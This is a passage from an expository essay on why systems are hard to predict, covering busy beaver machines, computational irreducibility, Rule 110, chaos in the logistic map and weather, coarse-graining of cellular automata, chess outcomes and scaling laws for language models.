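The six-state case is still open. bbchallenge's *BB(6)* listed 608 unsettled machines on 30 October 2026, counting equivalent ones once, and noted that AI systems had helped with many of the recent cases. One unsettled machine, Antihydra, generates a sequence that starts with 8. If a number x is even, the next number is 3x/2, and if x is odd, it is (3x − 1)/2, so the sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135. Antihydra runs until there have been more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If odd and even numbers turn up about equally often, as they seem to,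 this will never happen. Blanchard and colleagues put the probability that it does at about 10^−224,394,395, but nobody has proved that it won't. The same researchers predicted that S(6) will never be proved, knowing that earlier predictions of this kind had failed.

In June 2025, mxdys found the longest-running six-state machine known to stop. Three towers of powers, each of the form 10^10^10 and so on, give an idea of its running time. The first is slightly more than eight tens high, its value is the height of the second, and the second's value is the height of the third. The third tower's value is roughly the number of steps the machine takes. No computer could carry out so many steps, so researchers know that the machine stops only because they found rules that let them skip almost all of them. A machine that ran this long without such rules would stay on the list of unsettled cases.

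### Computational irreducibility

Such shortcuts exist in many familiar cases. For example, a formula gives the position of an idealised planet in a thousand years without tracing its path. In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram (1985) called a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find its result is to follow it step by step or watch it happen. He suggested that reducible processes, which do have a shortcut, "may well be the exception rather than the rule".

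Part of Wolfram's case for irreducibility is a new form of the diagonal argument. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), he pointed out that a universal system can imitate any other system, including one designed to predict its behaviour faster than it runs. A system that could always outrun the universal system in this way would therefore have to outrun itself. The argument is sound, apart from the extra steps the imitation takes, but it shows only that no method can outrun a universal system on every input. The rest of his case is a conjecture that most systems whose behaviour looks complex to people are also irreducible.

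Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1, which all update at the same time. Each cell's new value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight patterns, so a table of eight entries defines the automaton. There are 256 such tables, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255.

In Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if its two neighbours differ and 0 if they are the same. If the first row contains a single 1, the row after 1,024 steps contains exactly two, each 1,024 cells from the starting point. A similar shortcut gives any other row. Simulating the rule up to row n takes about n² cell updates, but Zwirn and Delahaye note that a program can compute the row directly in about n operations. They could see no comparable shortcut for Rule 30 or Rule 110, the kind of rules Wolfram had in mind.

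Wolfram emphasised how simple the rules behind complex behaviour can be. Like von Neumann, he held that working out the consequences of the rules takes more effort than stating them, but his thesis doesn't require the system to be complicated.

### Attempts to define it

Wolfram's definition fails if taken literally, because nobody has to compute every step of a cellular automaton. A cell's value ten steps from now depends on just 21 cells in the current row. A programmer can compute the result for all 2^21 (about two million) patterns of 21 cells in advance, store them in a table, and use it to move ten rows at a time. This speeds up simulation by at most a constant factor, so it isn't really a shortcut, but a good definition has to allow for it.

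Zwirn and Delahaye first considered defining irreducibility by the complexity of each state, for instance its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. They rejected this definition because some processes produce a single bit at each step, and a single bit is never complex, even if finding the thousandth one takes enormous effort.

Their own definition concerns the steps a program takes to reach its answer. A process is irreducible if every program that can compute its state n, for any given n, has to produce along the way, in order, data that nearly amount to states 1, 2, 3 and so on up to n. Data nearly amount to a state if a fixed second program can turn them into that state in much less time than the process takes for an average step. So no program can reach state n more than a constant factor faster than an efficient simulation that goes through every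 state.

*Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (Zwirn, 2013) relaxed the time limit for the second program. The old limit was too strict because, for an ordinary cellular automaton, even writing out a row takes about as long as an average step. The new limit is a constant multiple of that time, so a program that moves ten rows at a time still counts as following the path. Zwirn also separated processes that are irreducible at every n from those that are irreducible only at infinitely many n, and excluded any process that has no fastest program. Such processes exist, since the computer scientist Manuel Blum had constructed problems for which every program is much slower than some other program.

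So far, though, nothing has been proved to meet the definition. In 2011, Zwirn and Delahaye listed candidates that included Rule 30, Rule 110, the powers of 2 written in decimal, and the prime numbers. The powers of 2 and the primes were poor choices because both have shortcuts. Squaring 2 ten times gives 2^1024, so a program can skip nearly all the smaller powers, and Zwirn made much the same observation about powers of 3 in 2013. Known methods also find the nth prime without listing all the earlier ones. If specialists can overlook shortcuts like these, the failure to find one for Rule 30 is weak evidence that none exists. Zwirn also cites Reisinger and colleagues, who took a game with an easy shortcut and rewrote its rules in an equivalent form that made the process look irreducible.

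Later work has not closed this gap. *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (Azadi, 2025) defines a system as irreducible if, for almost all starting states, every prediction method takes time at least proportional to the number of steps. The absence of shortcuts follows directly from this definition, but that doesn't show that any particular system meets it. Krumm and Mueller's notion of computational sourcehood is stricter. As *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability* (2026) summarises it, a process has this property if anything that reproduces its behaviour must contain a representation of the process with the same structure.

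### Rule 110

More is known about Rule 110 than about the other candidates. A 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1, and every other cell keeps its value. From a single 1, the rule produces 11, then 111, 1101, 11111 and 110001. The pattern then becomes intricate.

Wolfram conjectured in 1985 that Rule 110 can carry out any computation, and Cook proved it in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata* (2004). The first row contains a central pattern with a different repeating pattern on each side. Together they encode a Turing machine and its tape, and the automaton simulates the machine. Because Rule 110 never stops, the halting problem has to be posed differently. According to *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (2024), it is undecidable, given the middle part of the first row, whether a particular pattern of cells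 known as F will ever appear.

Cook's original simulation of a Turing machine in Rule 110 seemed to need exponentially more steps than the machine itself. Neary and Woods (2006), in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, found a simulation that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows only as a fixed power of the machine's. They used this to prove that predicting t steps of Rule 110 is P-complete.

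P is the class of problems that one processor can solve in polynomial time. Some of them can be solved much faster with many processors. Adding up a million numbers takes one processor 999,999 additions in a row, but half a million processors can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in 20 rounds. NC is the class of problems that can be solved in a number of rounds that grows at most as a fixed power of the logarithm of the input's length, using a number of processors that grows at most as a fixed power of the length itself. A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be translated into it quickly enough that a speed-up of this kind for the P-complete problem would carry over to all of them.

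If enough processors could predict a million steps of Rule 110 in a few dozen rounds, and do comparably well for longer runs, every problem in P would have a similar speed-up, and P would equal NC. Most computer scientists think that P and NC are different, but this is unproven. The recent proofs by Anthropic and OpenAI that VP differs from VNP don't settle whether P equals NC. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes that result as an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, which is a separate question. Assumptions about computational difficulty are also not entirely safe. In October 2026, the blog Computational Complexity (2026) discussed a widely used one, the exponential time hypothesis, in the post "The Exponential Time Refutation".

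Even if P ≠ NC, Neary and Woods proved less than some later accounts suggest. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) infers from the universality of Rule 110 that finding a cell's value in a later row requires simulating each step in sequence, "without shortcuts". This is false, because a table can be used to advance ten rows at a time. P-completeness also doesn't rule out a parallel method that finds row t in only √t rounds, and it sets no useful limit on how fast a single processor could find it.

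The time-bounded halting theorem sets such a limit without any assumption, but the limit is low. The running times in *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007) imply that Rule 110 needs at most about t² log t steps to imitate t steps of a Turing machine. A general method for predicting s steps of Rule 110 must therefore take at least roughly √s steps on the hardest cases. Simulating s steps from a short central pattern updates about s² cells. For a million steps, the range is from about a thousand operations to about a trillion, and nobody has proved where the best method falls within it.

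### Single cases, typical cases and small machines

All these theorems are about whole classes of questions, and a class can be undecidable even if people can answer every question in it that they care about. In 1972 John Conway proved that no program can decide the halting problem for a broad family of number sequences. The best-known member of that family halves a number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. *Exploring Collatz Dynamics with Human-LLM Collaboration* (2026) points out that Conway's theorem doesn't imply that questions about this particular sequence are undecidable.

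A single machine can have undecidable behaviour only if it has infinitely many possible inputs, as the universal machine does. A machine with finitely many possible inputs has a lookup table that lists its response to each, and anyone who has the table can predict the machine at once. Compiling the table may be impractical, but the halting theorem doesn't rule it out. In the simplest case, a single question with a definite answer, some very short program prints that answer.

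People may still be unable to tell whether a particular machine stops, but this can change. One Turing machine with 744 states stops only if the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is false. For years nobody could predict whether it would stop. Aaronson reports that Anthropic has now proved a more general version of the hypothesis, which means this machine runs forever. A 748-state machine is harder to predict. It searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory, which are enough for almost all of mathematics, and stops if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, it runs forever, but by another theorem of Gödel's nobody can prove this from the axioms.

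The time-bounded theorem is also about worst cases. Every general method is slow on some program, namely the D built from that method, but may be fast on nearly all others. The deciders settled all but 13 of more than 181 million five-state machines. Similarly, no generally fast method is known for the large group of problems called NP-complete, but Computational Complexity notes that programs often solve the instances that come up in practice or find good approximate solutions.

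Finally, the theorems don't show that prediction gets harder in proportion to a machine's size. A million-line program that prints the numbers from one to a million, one per line, is easy to predict. Yet *Small weakly universal Turing machines* describes a machine with two states, four symbols and only eight table entries that can carry out any computation if its tape starts with a suitable repeating pattern. There is therefore no general way to predict what this machine will do, although von Neumann expected prediction to become harder than construction only in very complicated automata. The difficulty of the hardest machine does grow with size, since S(n) rises from 107 to 47,176,870 to a tower of towers as n goes from four to six.

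## Is complexity what makes a system hard to predict?

Mayer used the double pendulum to argue that complexity has little to do with the Q-gap. A double pendulum is one pendulum hanging from the end of another, and its equations fit on a few lines. It is hard to predict because it is chaotic, so a tiny difference in how it starts grows exponentially. On this view, chaos and Kolmogorov complexity are separate properties of a program, and the phrase "complicated mechanism" doesn't distinguish them.

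The double pendulum isn't always chaotic, though. Cabrera, Leonel and Marti (2023), in *Regular and chaotic phase space fraction in the double pendulum*, found that regular motion predominates at low energies, chaotic motion becomes abundant as the energy rises, and regular motion predominates again at still higher energies, where gravity matters less. A real double pendulum also has friction, so it always ends up at rest, hanging straight down, as UNLV's *A long-exposure photograph illustrating the double pendulum and chaos* points out. Mayer's example works only if "what it does" means the exact position of the arms at a given moment during a fairly energetic swing.

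### How fast errors grow

Suppose someone measures the starting state of a system with a small error δ₀ and then calculates what happens next. In a chaotic system, the error after a time t is roughly

δ₀ e^(λt)

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the average rate at which nearby starting states move apart. (A system with many variables has many such exponents, and λ is the largest.) If λ is positive, the system is chaotic. A forecaster who can tolerate an error of Δ can therefore predict up to a time of about

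T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

This is the prediction horizon. It grows only with the logarithm of measurement accuracy. Measuring the initial state a thousand times more accurately adds about 6.9/λ, and another thousandfold improvement adds the same amount again.

The formula gives only a typical value, and *Predictability*, by Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, calls it too naive for realistic systems. They tested it on three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a simplified model of convection. At the usual setting, the horizon averaged 10.8 time units, with a standard deviation of about 1.8. At another setting, where calm stretches alternate with bursts of rapid error growth, it averaged 8.2, with a standard deviation of about 4.4. The system is a little less predictable on average at the second setting, and it is much harder to know how long any particular forecast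 will last.

### A chaotic rule with an exact formula

One of the simplest chaotic systems is a rule that turns a number x between 0 and 1 into 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.1, it gives 0.36, then 0.9216, then about 0.289. For this rule λ = ln 2, or about 0.69, so an error typically doubles at each step.

If the starting value is off by 10⁻¹⁰, the error is about a thousand times larger after ten steps and a million times larger after twenty. After about ln(10¹⁰)/ln 2 ≈ 33 steps, it is as large as the whole range from 0 to 1. Starting with ten more correct digits delays this by about 33 steps.

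Yet this rule has an exact formula. Write x as sin²θ, where θ is an angle. Since sin²(2θ) = 4 sin²θ (1 − sin²θ), applying the rule to x just doubles θ. After n steps the value is

xₙ = sin²(2ⁿ arcsin √x₀)

Angelidis, Makris and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?*, credit the formula to Stanislaw Ulam and von Neumann. The formula gives the millionth value without computing the 999,999 before it, so the rule, though chaotic, is not computationally irreducible.

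The formula doesn't let you predict further ahead, however, because it multiplies any error in the starting angle by 2ⁿ. Angelidis and colleagues tested this using 500 digits and stopping when the error passed 0.01. The formula lasted 1,659 steps and step-by-step calculation lasted 1,656. To find the millionth value by either method, you need to know x₀ to about 300,000 digits.

Prediction can stop being difficult if you know the starting value exactly. Angelidis and colleagues replaced x with y, where x = sin²(πy/2). The rule then doubles y if y is below 1/2 and otherwise replaces it with 2(1 − y). A computer can do this without rounding if y is a fraction. For example, 3/7 leads to 6/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and those three values then repeat forever. They used ten-digit arithmetic only to convert y back to x, and calculated 10,000 steps with no error above 5 × 10⁻¹¹.

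Busy beavers are extremely hard to predict even though their starting state, a tape of all zeros, is known exactly. The difficulty comes from irreducibility, which makes prediction depend on the amount of calculation, whereas chaos makes it depend on information about the starting state.

The map's long-run behaviour is also easy to predict, even from a poorly measured start. *On a generalization of the logistic map* gives the density of its values as 1/(π√(x(1 − x))), which is highest near 0 and 1. For almost every starting value, the average is 1/2, and the sequence spends a third of its time in each of three ranges: below 0.25, between 0.25 and 0.75, and above 0.75. The exceptions include 0.75, which the rule leaves unchanged.

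### Adding more parts

Mayer's claim that extra complexity adds little difficulty is roughly right if the extra parts are like the old ones. *Mechanics and Thermodynamics of a New Minimal Model of the Atmosphere* (2020) compares versions of a simple atmosphere with 18, 36 and 72 grid points. When the full list of Lyapunov exponents for each version is plotted at the same width, the three curves almost coincide, so the largest exponent and the horizon hardly change. Physics can also limit how fast errors grow. Das (2026), in *Geometry- and inertia-limited chaotic growth in classical many-body systems*, derives an upper limit on λ from the inertia of the parts and the curvature of the potential describing the forces between them.

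More parts can even remove chaos. In 1996 Lorenz proposed a ring of variables that stand for the weather at points around a circle of latitude. Each one changes according to the same equation:

dXₖ/dt = (Xₖ₊₁ − Xₖ₋₂) Xₖ₋₁ − Xₖ + F

where F is a constant that drives the motion. *Analysing spatially extended high-dimensional dynamics by recurrence plots* (2014) describes a ring that is periodic with 38 variables and chaotic with 47, at the same F of 5. As the ring grew from 10 variables to 50, the two kinds of behaviour kept alternating.

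A forecaster does need more information for a larger ring, though. Karimi (2009), in *Extensive Chaos in the Lorenz-96 Model*, found that where such a ring is chaotic, the dimension of the chaos (roughly, how many numbers it takes to specify the state) increases on average in proportion to the ring's size. A ring twice as large can be predicted about as far ahead, but predicting all of it takes about twice as many measurements.

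These examples are a weaker test of Mayer's claim than they seem, because adding parts to these systems barely increases their Kolmogorov complexity. A program that simulates 1,000 variables on the ring is barely longer than one that simulates 10, since only the number of variables changes. The same is true of a pendulum with more identical arms.

Adding parts of a different kind can make a system much harder to predict. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, studied a version of Lorenz's ring in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast, small ones. They trained a neural network to predict the slow variables from data that left out the fast ones. Errors grew about eight times as fast in the full system as in the network's predictions. By the horizon formula, the fast variables would shorten the forecast of the slow ones by about the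 same factor, although describing them takes only one more equation.

### Length and predictability

Mayer is right that a system's length of description and its predictability can vary separately:

| | Easy to predict | Hard to predict |
|---|---|---|
| **Short description** | A single pendulum | A double pendulum on an energetic swing |
| **Long description** | A program that stores and prints the million random digits that the RAND Corporation published in 1955 | The weather three weeks from now |

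The RAND digits take up about 3.3 million bits, and a program that prints them almost certainly can't be much shorter than that, but anyone with the program can read off the next digit. The weather belongs in the bottom row. The laws of fluid motion are short, but an accurate description of the atmosphere also needs the height and surface of the land, the temperature of the sea and much else.

The table counts against any general rule that systems with long descriptions are hard to predict. If "complicated" means having a long description, von Neumann's claim is such a rule, and the RAND program is a counterexample.

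The two properties aren't completely independent, however. Boffetta and colleagues imagine sending a friend on Mars a record of a chaotic sequence, accurate to within some tolerance. You can send the rule and a precise starting value, let the friend calculate until the error reaches the tolerance, then send a fresh value, and so on. For a rule that acts on a single number, this takes λ/ln 2 bits per step on average, however short the rule is. For 4x(1 − x), that is one bit per step, the same as for reporting a series of coin tosses. Boffetta and colleagues cite a theorem that, for almost every starting value, no encoding uses fewer bits per step in the long run.

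So a chaotic rule can be short while nearly every history it produces has a long description. The extra length comes from the starting value. *Compressibility, Laws of Nature, Initial Conditions and Complexity* (Chibbaro and Vulpiani, 2017) makes the same point about physics, where a law may be short but the initial conditions it applies to are generally incompressible. Mayer's two properties are clearly distinct only if Kolmogorov complexity refers to the rule alone.

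Fresh measurements also let engineers control systems whose distant future they can't predict. *The Experimental Multi-Arm Pendulum on a Cart* (2022) lists many projects that swing up double and triple pendulums and balance them upright. A controller that keeps measuring the arms needs to predict only a moment ahead.

### Would more computing power predict the rain?

Mayer also argued that someone with a perfect model of low-level physics who still couldn't predict tomorrow's rain would mainly lack computing power. In practice, forecasters also don't know the exact state of the atmosphere today, and there may be a limit on how far ahead anyone can forecast from imperfect measurements, however good they become.

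Lorenz proposed such a limit in 1969. In the rule 4x(1 − x), every extra digit buys the same number of steps, so the horizon has no upper bound. In the atmosphere, small eddies change faster than large ones, so the smallest errors grow fastest. Suppose an error takes one day to spread from eddies of 500 km to eddies of 1,000 km. In the standard theory of turbulence, each halving of the scale multiplies this time by about 0.63. An error that starts in very small eddies then reaches 1,000 km after at most

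1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + … ≈ 2.7 days

Measuring ever smaller eddies can't push the horizon beyond this sum. The figures are only illustrative, and the usual estimate for the real atmosphere is about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) attributes that estimate to the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues, and reports that newer models extend it modestly.

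Mayer's thought experiment avoids Lorenz's limit by assuming perfect knowledge of the starting state. But the atmosphere contains about 10⁴⁴ molecules, and no computer could store the state of each one. Quantum mechanics also rules out measuring the exact position and momentum of even one molecule at the same time.

Recent weather models are evidence about how much computing power forecasting needs. A physics-based model calculates the weather from the equations of fluid motion. A learned model is a neural network trained on about 40 years of past weather to predict the atmosphere's state some hours ahead from its current state. Hassanzadeh and colleagues report that learned models beat the best physics-based ones on many standard measures while using orders of magnitude less computation. Earlier researchers had doubted that past data could produce such forecasts. One estimated that it would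 take about 10³⁰ years of records, though that estimate was for a simpler method that looks for a past day resembling today.

The learned models succeed without reproducing the rapid growth of very small errors seen in physics-based models. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute both the success and the missing error growth to coarse-graining, which keeps only some large-scale quantities. On their account, a network learns the average effect of small, fast motions without tracking them, so it avoids the errors those motions would amplify. In their experiments with Lorenz's ring, networks trained on all the variables at every time-step behaved more like the true system but predicted the slow variables about seven times worse.

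They found a similar trade-off in Pangu-Weather, a set of learned models that advance the weather by different intervals. The 24-hour model made useful forecasts for 9.3 days, compared with only 2.0 days for the 1-hour model, which takes 24 times as many steps to cover the same period. Those extra steps could also explain the result, because the network adds some error at each one. The ring experiments make coarse-graining a more plausible explanation, because networks that took the shortest steps but saw only the slow variables didn't lose their skill in the same way.

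Learned weather models have succeeded mostly at predicting large-scale patterns. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather* (2026) cites tests in which the models placed weather systems accurately but produced forecasts that were too smooth and underestimated extreme wind and rain.

Better starting states may matter more than faster computers. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* describes using a learned model to adjust the starting states of forecasts for past dates, which kept the forecasts skilful for at least 33 days. Forecasters can't do this in real time, because the adjustment relies on knowing what the weather did next. The result shows that better starting states exist, but not that anyone could find them in time. Learned models also lack the rapid growth of small errors behind Lorenz's limit, so they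 are a poor tool for measuring that limit.

Mayer's explanation therefore doesn't fit forecasting in practice, where less computation has given better results. It fits the thought experiment better, because someone who had the exact laws and the exact starting state would lack only the means to calculate, at least if quantum randomness is set aside. But that is a strange objection to the Q-gap, which rime had already described as a computational gap.

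### Is the shorter or less chaotic program easier to understand?

Mayer's most general claim was that increasing either a program's chaos or its Kolmogorov complexity, while the other stays fixed, always makes the program less interpretable. Mayer limited the claim to optimal algorithms, which excludes haphazard collections of rules that people use because they haven't found the right method.

The claim about chaos fails for the family of rules x → μx(1 − x), where μ is a constant. *Invariant density statistical quantifiers and a temperature for the logistic map* (2025) explains that chaos begins at μ ≈ 3.57 and that in general nobody has a formula for how the values are distributed, so researchers have to compute the distribution numerically. At μ = 4, the most chaotic setting, there are exact formulas for both the distribution and the sequence itself. Raising μ from 3.9 to 4 therefore makes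 the rule more chaotic but easier to understand, without making it longer to write down. Such cases are rare, so the claim may still usually be true.

The claim about Kolmogorov complexity has a simpler counterexample. The RAND program is far longer than the five-state busy beaver, yet a reader can understand the RAND program at a glance, but not the busy beaver. Neither is chaotic in the sense of amplifying small errors in a starting state, since each has only one starting state. Mayer could reply that the busy beaver is chaotic in a looser sense, but if "chaotic" just means hard to predict, half of the claim becomes nearly true by definition.

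Mayer made an exception for short but obscure programs, such as those written for code golf, a game in which the shortest working program wins. Mayer wanted programs to be both simple and laid out in the clearest way. This exception removes much of the claim's content, because Kolmogorov complexity is defined by the shortest possible program, the one that would win at code golf. A clearly written sorting program and a golfed version with the same behaviour have the same Kolmogorov complexity if it refers to what they do, but if it refers to their text, the golfed version usually has the lower complexity, though it is harder to read. Mayer seems to mean the length of the clearest program, which has no standard mathematical definition. Kolmogorov complexity has one, but Boffetta and colleagues note that no general method can compute it.

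A short description can also specify something with a great deal of structure. *Complexity and Intelligence*, an essay on LessWrong, describes a thought experiment in which simulated organisms compete and evolve for a trillion years. The winner could be extremely intricate, but its Kolmogorov complexity is no greater than that of the tournament's code, because running the code produces it. Someone with the code would have a short, complete recipe for the organism but would still have to find out how its body worked.

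Chaos also has little to do with von Neumann's triangles. Small changes to a figure usually don't affect whether people see a triangle, whereas small changes to a double pendulum's starting position can greatly alter its motion. If there is no short rule for what counts as a triangle, that would be a matter of Kolmogorov complexity, the other of Mayer's two properties.

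## Is it easier to say what a complicated machine does than how it works?

In Dijkstra's version, it is usually easier to describe what a complicated mechanism does than how it works. Some of the clearest evidence for this comes from water and air, which nobody designed.

### Water and air

The surface tension of water, one of rime's examples, is about 73 millinewtons per metre at room temperature. You can use this number to predict which small objects the surface of water will hold up, without knowing about molecules. A needle lying on water touches the surface along both sides, so the surface can support at most 2 × 0.073 = 0.146 newtons per metre of needle. A steel needle about 1.5 mm thick weighs roughly that much per metre. Thinner needles can float if laid down gently, and much thicker ones sink.

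rime thought the number would also be useful for building boats, but surface tension can hold up less than 200 grams of a boat that measures 25 metres around at the water. Boats float because they displace water. The argument survives the mistake, because Archimedes' principle predicts how deep a hull will sit from its weight and shape, and it needs no theory of molecules either.

The ideal gas law is a similar case:

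PV = nRT

Here P is the pressure, V the volume, n the amount of gas, T the temperature above absolute zero, and R a constant. If you heat a sealed can of air from 20°C to 80°C, T rises from 293 to 353 kelvins, so the pressure rises by about a fifth. Robert Boyle published the part of the law that relates pressure to volume in 1662, long before physicists agreed that gases consist of molecules. It would be hopeless to follow the molecules instead, because each one's path is chaotic and, as *Prediction* (2010) notes, becomes unpredictable after a few collisions.

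The law works because averages over many molecules hardly vary. If a box holds N molecules, the number in its left half typically differs from N/2 by a fraction of about 1/√N. With 100 molecules that is 10%, and with 10^24, roughly the number in 40 litres of air, it is one part in a trillion. Adding molecules therefore makes the pressure easier to predict and the individual paths harder to follow. With only two molecules, the collisions are easy to work out, but the pressure on a wall is zero except when one of them hits it. So a gas fits both halves of Dijkstra's sentence, including the change from simple to complicated, but only because its molecules are alike and mostly move independently. The parts of a car engine aren't and don't, so you couldn't predict what the engine does by averaging over them.

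Both examples also have limits that you can't learn from the numbers alone. A little soap can halve water's surface tension, and then the needle sinks. If you compress carbon dioxide at 20°C, the pressure at first rises much as the gas law predicts, but at about 57 atmospheres the gas begins to turn into liquid and the pressure stops rising. In the same comment, rime said that a picture of water molecules clinging together, like people in a crowd holding hands, gives vaguer predictions than the number 73 but applies more widely. The picture suggests that a drop on a plastic table will form a ball. It also prompts someone to ask what happens in a tube whose walls attract water more strongly than water attracts itself.

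### Predicting a win without predicting the moves

Averaging can't explain why people can predict the winner of a chess game. Yudkowsky, a weak player by his own account, can predict that Garry Kasparov would beat him, but he can't foresee Kasparov's moves. If he could, he could play them himself and would be at least as strong as Kasparov.

Yudkowsky made this point more precise with a thought experiment. He writes down how likely he thinks Kasparov is to make each legal move in any position, and a computer picks its moves at random with those probabilities. His forecast of the computer's next move is then always the same as his forecast of Kasparov's would be, yet he expects to beat the computer and lose to Kasparov. If the computer makes a move he thought unlikely, it has probably blundered, whereas if Kasparov does, Yudkowsky has probably missed something. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy,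 2019) quotes his 2008 conclusion that intelligence is not unpredictable in the way a random number generator is.

Predicting the result must therefore use information that predicting single moves leaves out. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky identified this information as knowledge of the player's goal and how good the player is at achieving it. Similarly, a visitor to an unfamiliar city can't predict each turn a friend will take on the way to the airport, but can predict that they will get there.

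Readers of the essay thought this less remarkable than Yudkowsky did. One pointed out that a thermostat set to 20°C makes the temperature of a room predictable, although nobody can say when the heating will come on without knowing the weather and the number of guests. The thermostat mostly cancels out whatever pushes the temperature away from 20°C. Another brought up pinball, where the ball's path is unpredictable but it nearly always ends up in the hole. A third replied that pinball is different because if you know how likely the ball is to bounce each way at every bumper, you can work out where it will end up without considering any goal, whereas you can't work out who will win from Yudkowsky's probabilities for Kasparov's moves.

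The Elo formula turns a player's ability into a number. A player with a 400-point lead is expected to score ten points from every eleven games. The formula assumes that players can be placed on a single scale. If A leads B by 400 points and B leads C by 400, it predicts that A will score 100 points from every 101 games against C, even if the two have never met.

A machine's past behavior can be a very poor guide to what it will do in new situations. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program that won most of its games against KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, even though human amateurs could beat the new program. It won by steering KataGo into positions that KataGo misjudged. KataGo's rating came from games against more normal opponents and didn't reveal this weakness.

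How predictable an opponent seems also depends on which of its actions we ask about. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) observes that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. The second prediction relies on a fact about how the program works, namely that it can only output moves.

### Large-scale rules for cellular automata

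Coarse-graining, which helped neural networks forecast the weather, also works on many cellular automata. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether a process that is irreducible cell by cell can still be predictable on a larger scale. They tried to coarse-grain all 256 of the simple rules that Wolfram numbered.

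They divided the row into blocks of N cells and replaced each block with one new cell. A fixed table gave the new cell's value for every pattern the block could hold. Several patterns shared a value, so the conversion lost information. They then looked for a rule that would advance the new row by one step for every N steps of the old one. For every possible starting row, converting the row and then running the new rule once had to give exactly the same result as running the original automaton for N steps and then converting the row.

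Under Rule 146, for example, a cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours read 001, 100 or 111, and otherwise it becomes 0. The resulting pattern looks random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of three and replaced each block with a single cell, which was 1 only if the whole block was 111. The new row follows Rule 128, under which a cell is 1 at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are 1 now.

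You can check by hand why this works. Under Rule 146, three 1s in a row can come only from five 1s in a row one step earlier, so a long run of 1s loses one cell from each end at every step. A run of 1,001 shrinks to three after 499 steps, whatever the surrounding cells are. The forecast gives no information about the single 1s and pairs of 1s that make the pattern look random.

They coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules. The exceptions were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and equivalents. These may have coarse versions that nobody has found, because the search was limited. A block of four cells allows 65,534 useful tables with two values, and a block of five allows more than four billion.

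The figure of 240 is less impressive than it sounds, because many of the 256 rules already behave simply, and the simplest coarse version of Rule 110, which can carry out any computation, contains almost no information. It uses blocks of five cells and makes the new cell 1 only if the block is 01010. Rule 110 never produces that pattern, so every new cell is 0 from the first step onwards. The prediction is exact, but it only establishes that 01010 will not reappear. *Prediction* overstates this result when it describes Rule 110 as becoming "relatively simple and predictable" under this treatment.

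Their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, has more informative examples. Rule 184 is a toy model of traffic, in which a car moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty. With blocks of two cells, its coarse version has three values that roughly correspond to empty road, flowing traffic and a jam, and it predicts where the jams will be without tracking any car. Albert and Culik designed another of the examples, an automaton with 14 possible values per cell that can imitate every other automaton. They left parts of its table blank. When Israeli and Goldenfeld filled these in suitably, they found a coarse version in which every cell keeps its value. This version shows three kinds of lasting structure but leaves out the more complicated activity.

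So even a machine that can carry out any computation may have features that are easy to predict. Israeli and Goldenfeld concluded that irreducibility is a poor measure of how complex a physical system is, since physicists usually want only large-scale information. But they searched for whichever features happened to be predictable. Someone who instead starts by asking whether the pattern called F will ever appear in Rule 110 has no general method for finding the answer.

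### Forecasting language models

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 13% would have a loss of about 2.04.

Before training a large model, engineers often train several small ones and fit a formula, called a scaling law, to their losses. A widely used one, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, is

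L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The engineers estimate E, A, B, α and β from the small models, then put in the N and D of the large one. If α is 1/3, doubling the number of weights reduces the term A/N^α by about 21%. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so engineers with a fixed amount of computing power can also use the formula to choose the N and D that give the lowest loss.

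*Meta Models* (2026) reports a test on a large model that the Marin project was still training. In August 2026 the researchers committed to a forecast of the model's loss, based on four smaller runs and the first 4% of the large one. Over the next 14 measurements, the forecast was off by 0.022 on average, while Marin's own scaling law was off by 0.058. The run crashed in September, about 15% of the way through, so the forecast of the final loss could not be checked.

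Loss is an average over an enormous amount of text, and it doesn't directly show what a model can do. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, tried to forecast scores on particular tests straight from the amount of computation C used in training. Their formula is

−ln Q = A/C^α

where Q is the share of questions the model gets right, adjusted for guessing. Suppose a model gets half of them right and α is 0.2. With ten times the computation, −ln Q falls from 0.69 to 0.44, so the model should get about 65% right. They fitted the formula to smaller models and used it to predict larger ones that took up to 6.7 times as much computation. Across 12 tests, the average error was two percentage points. The worst was 5.6 points, on a set of school mathematics problems.

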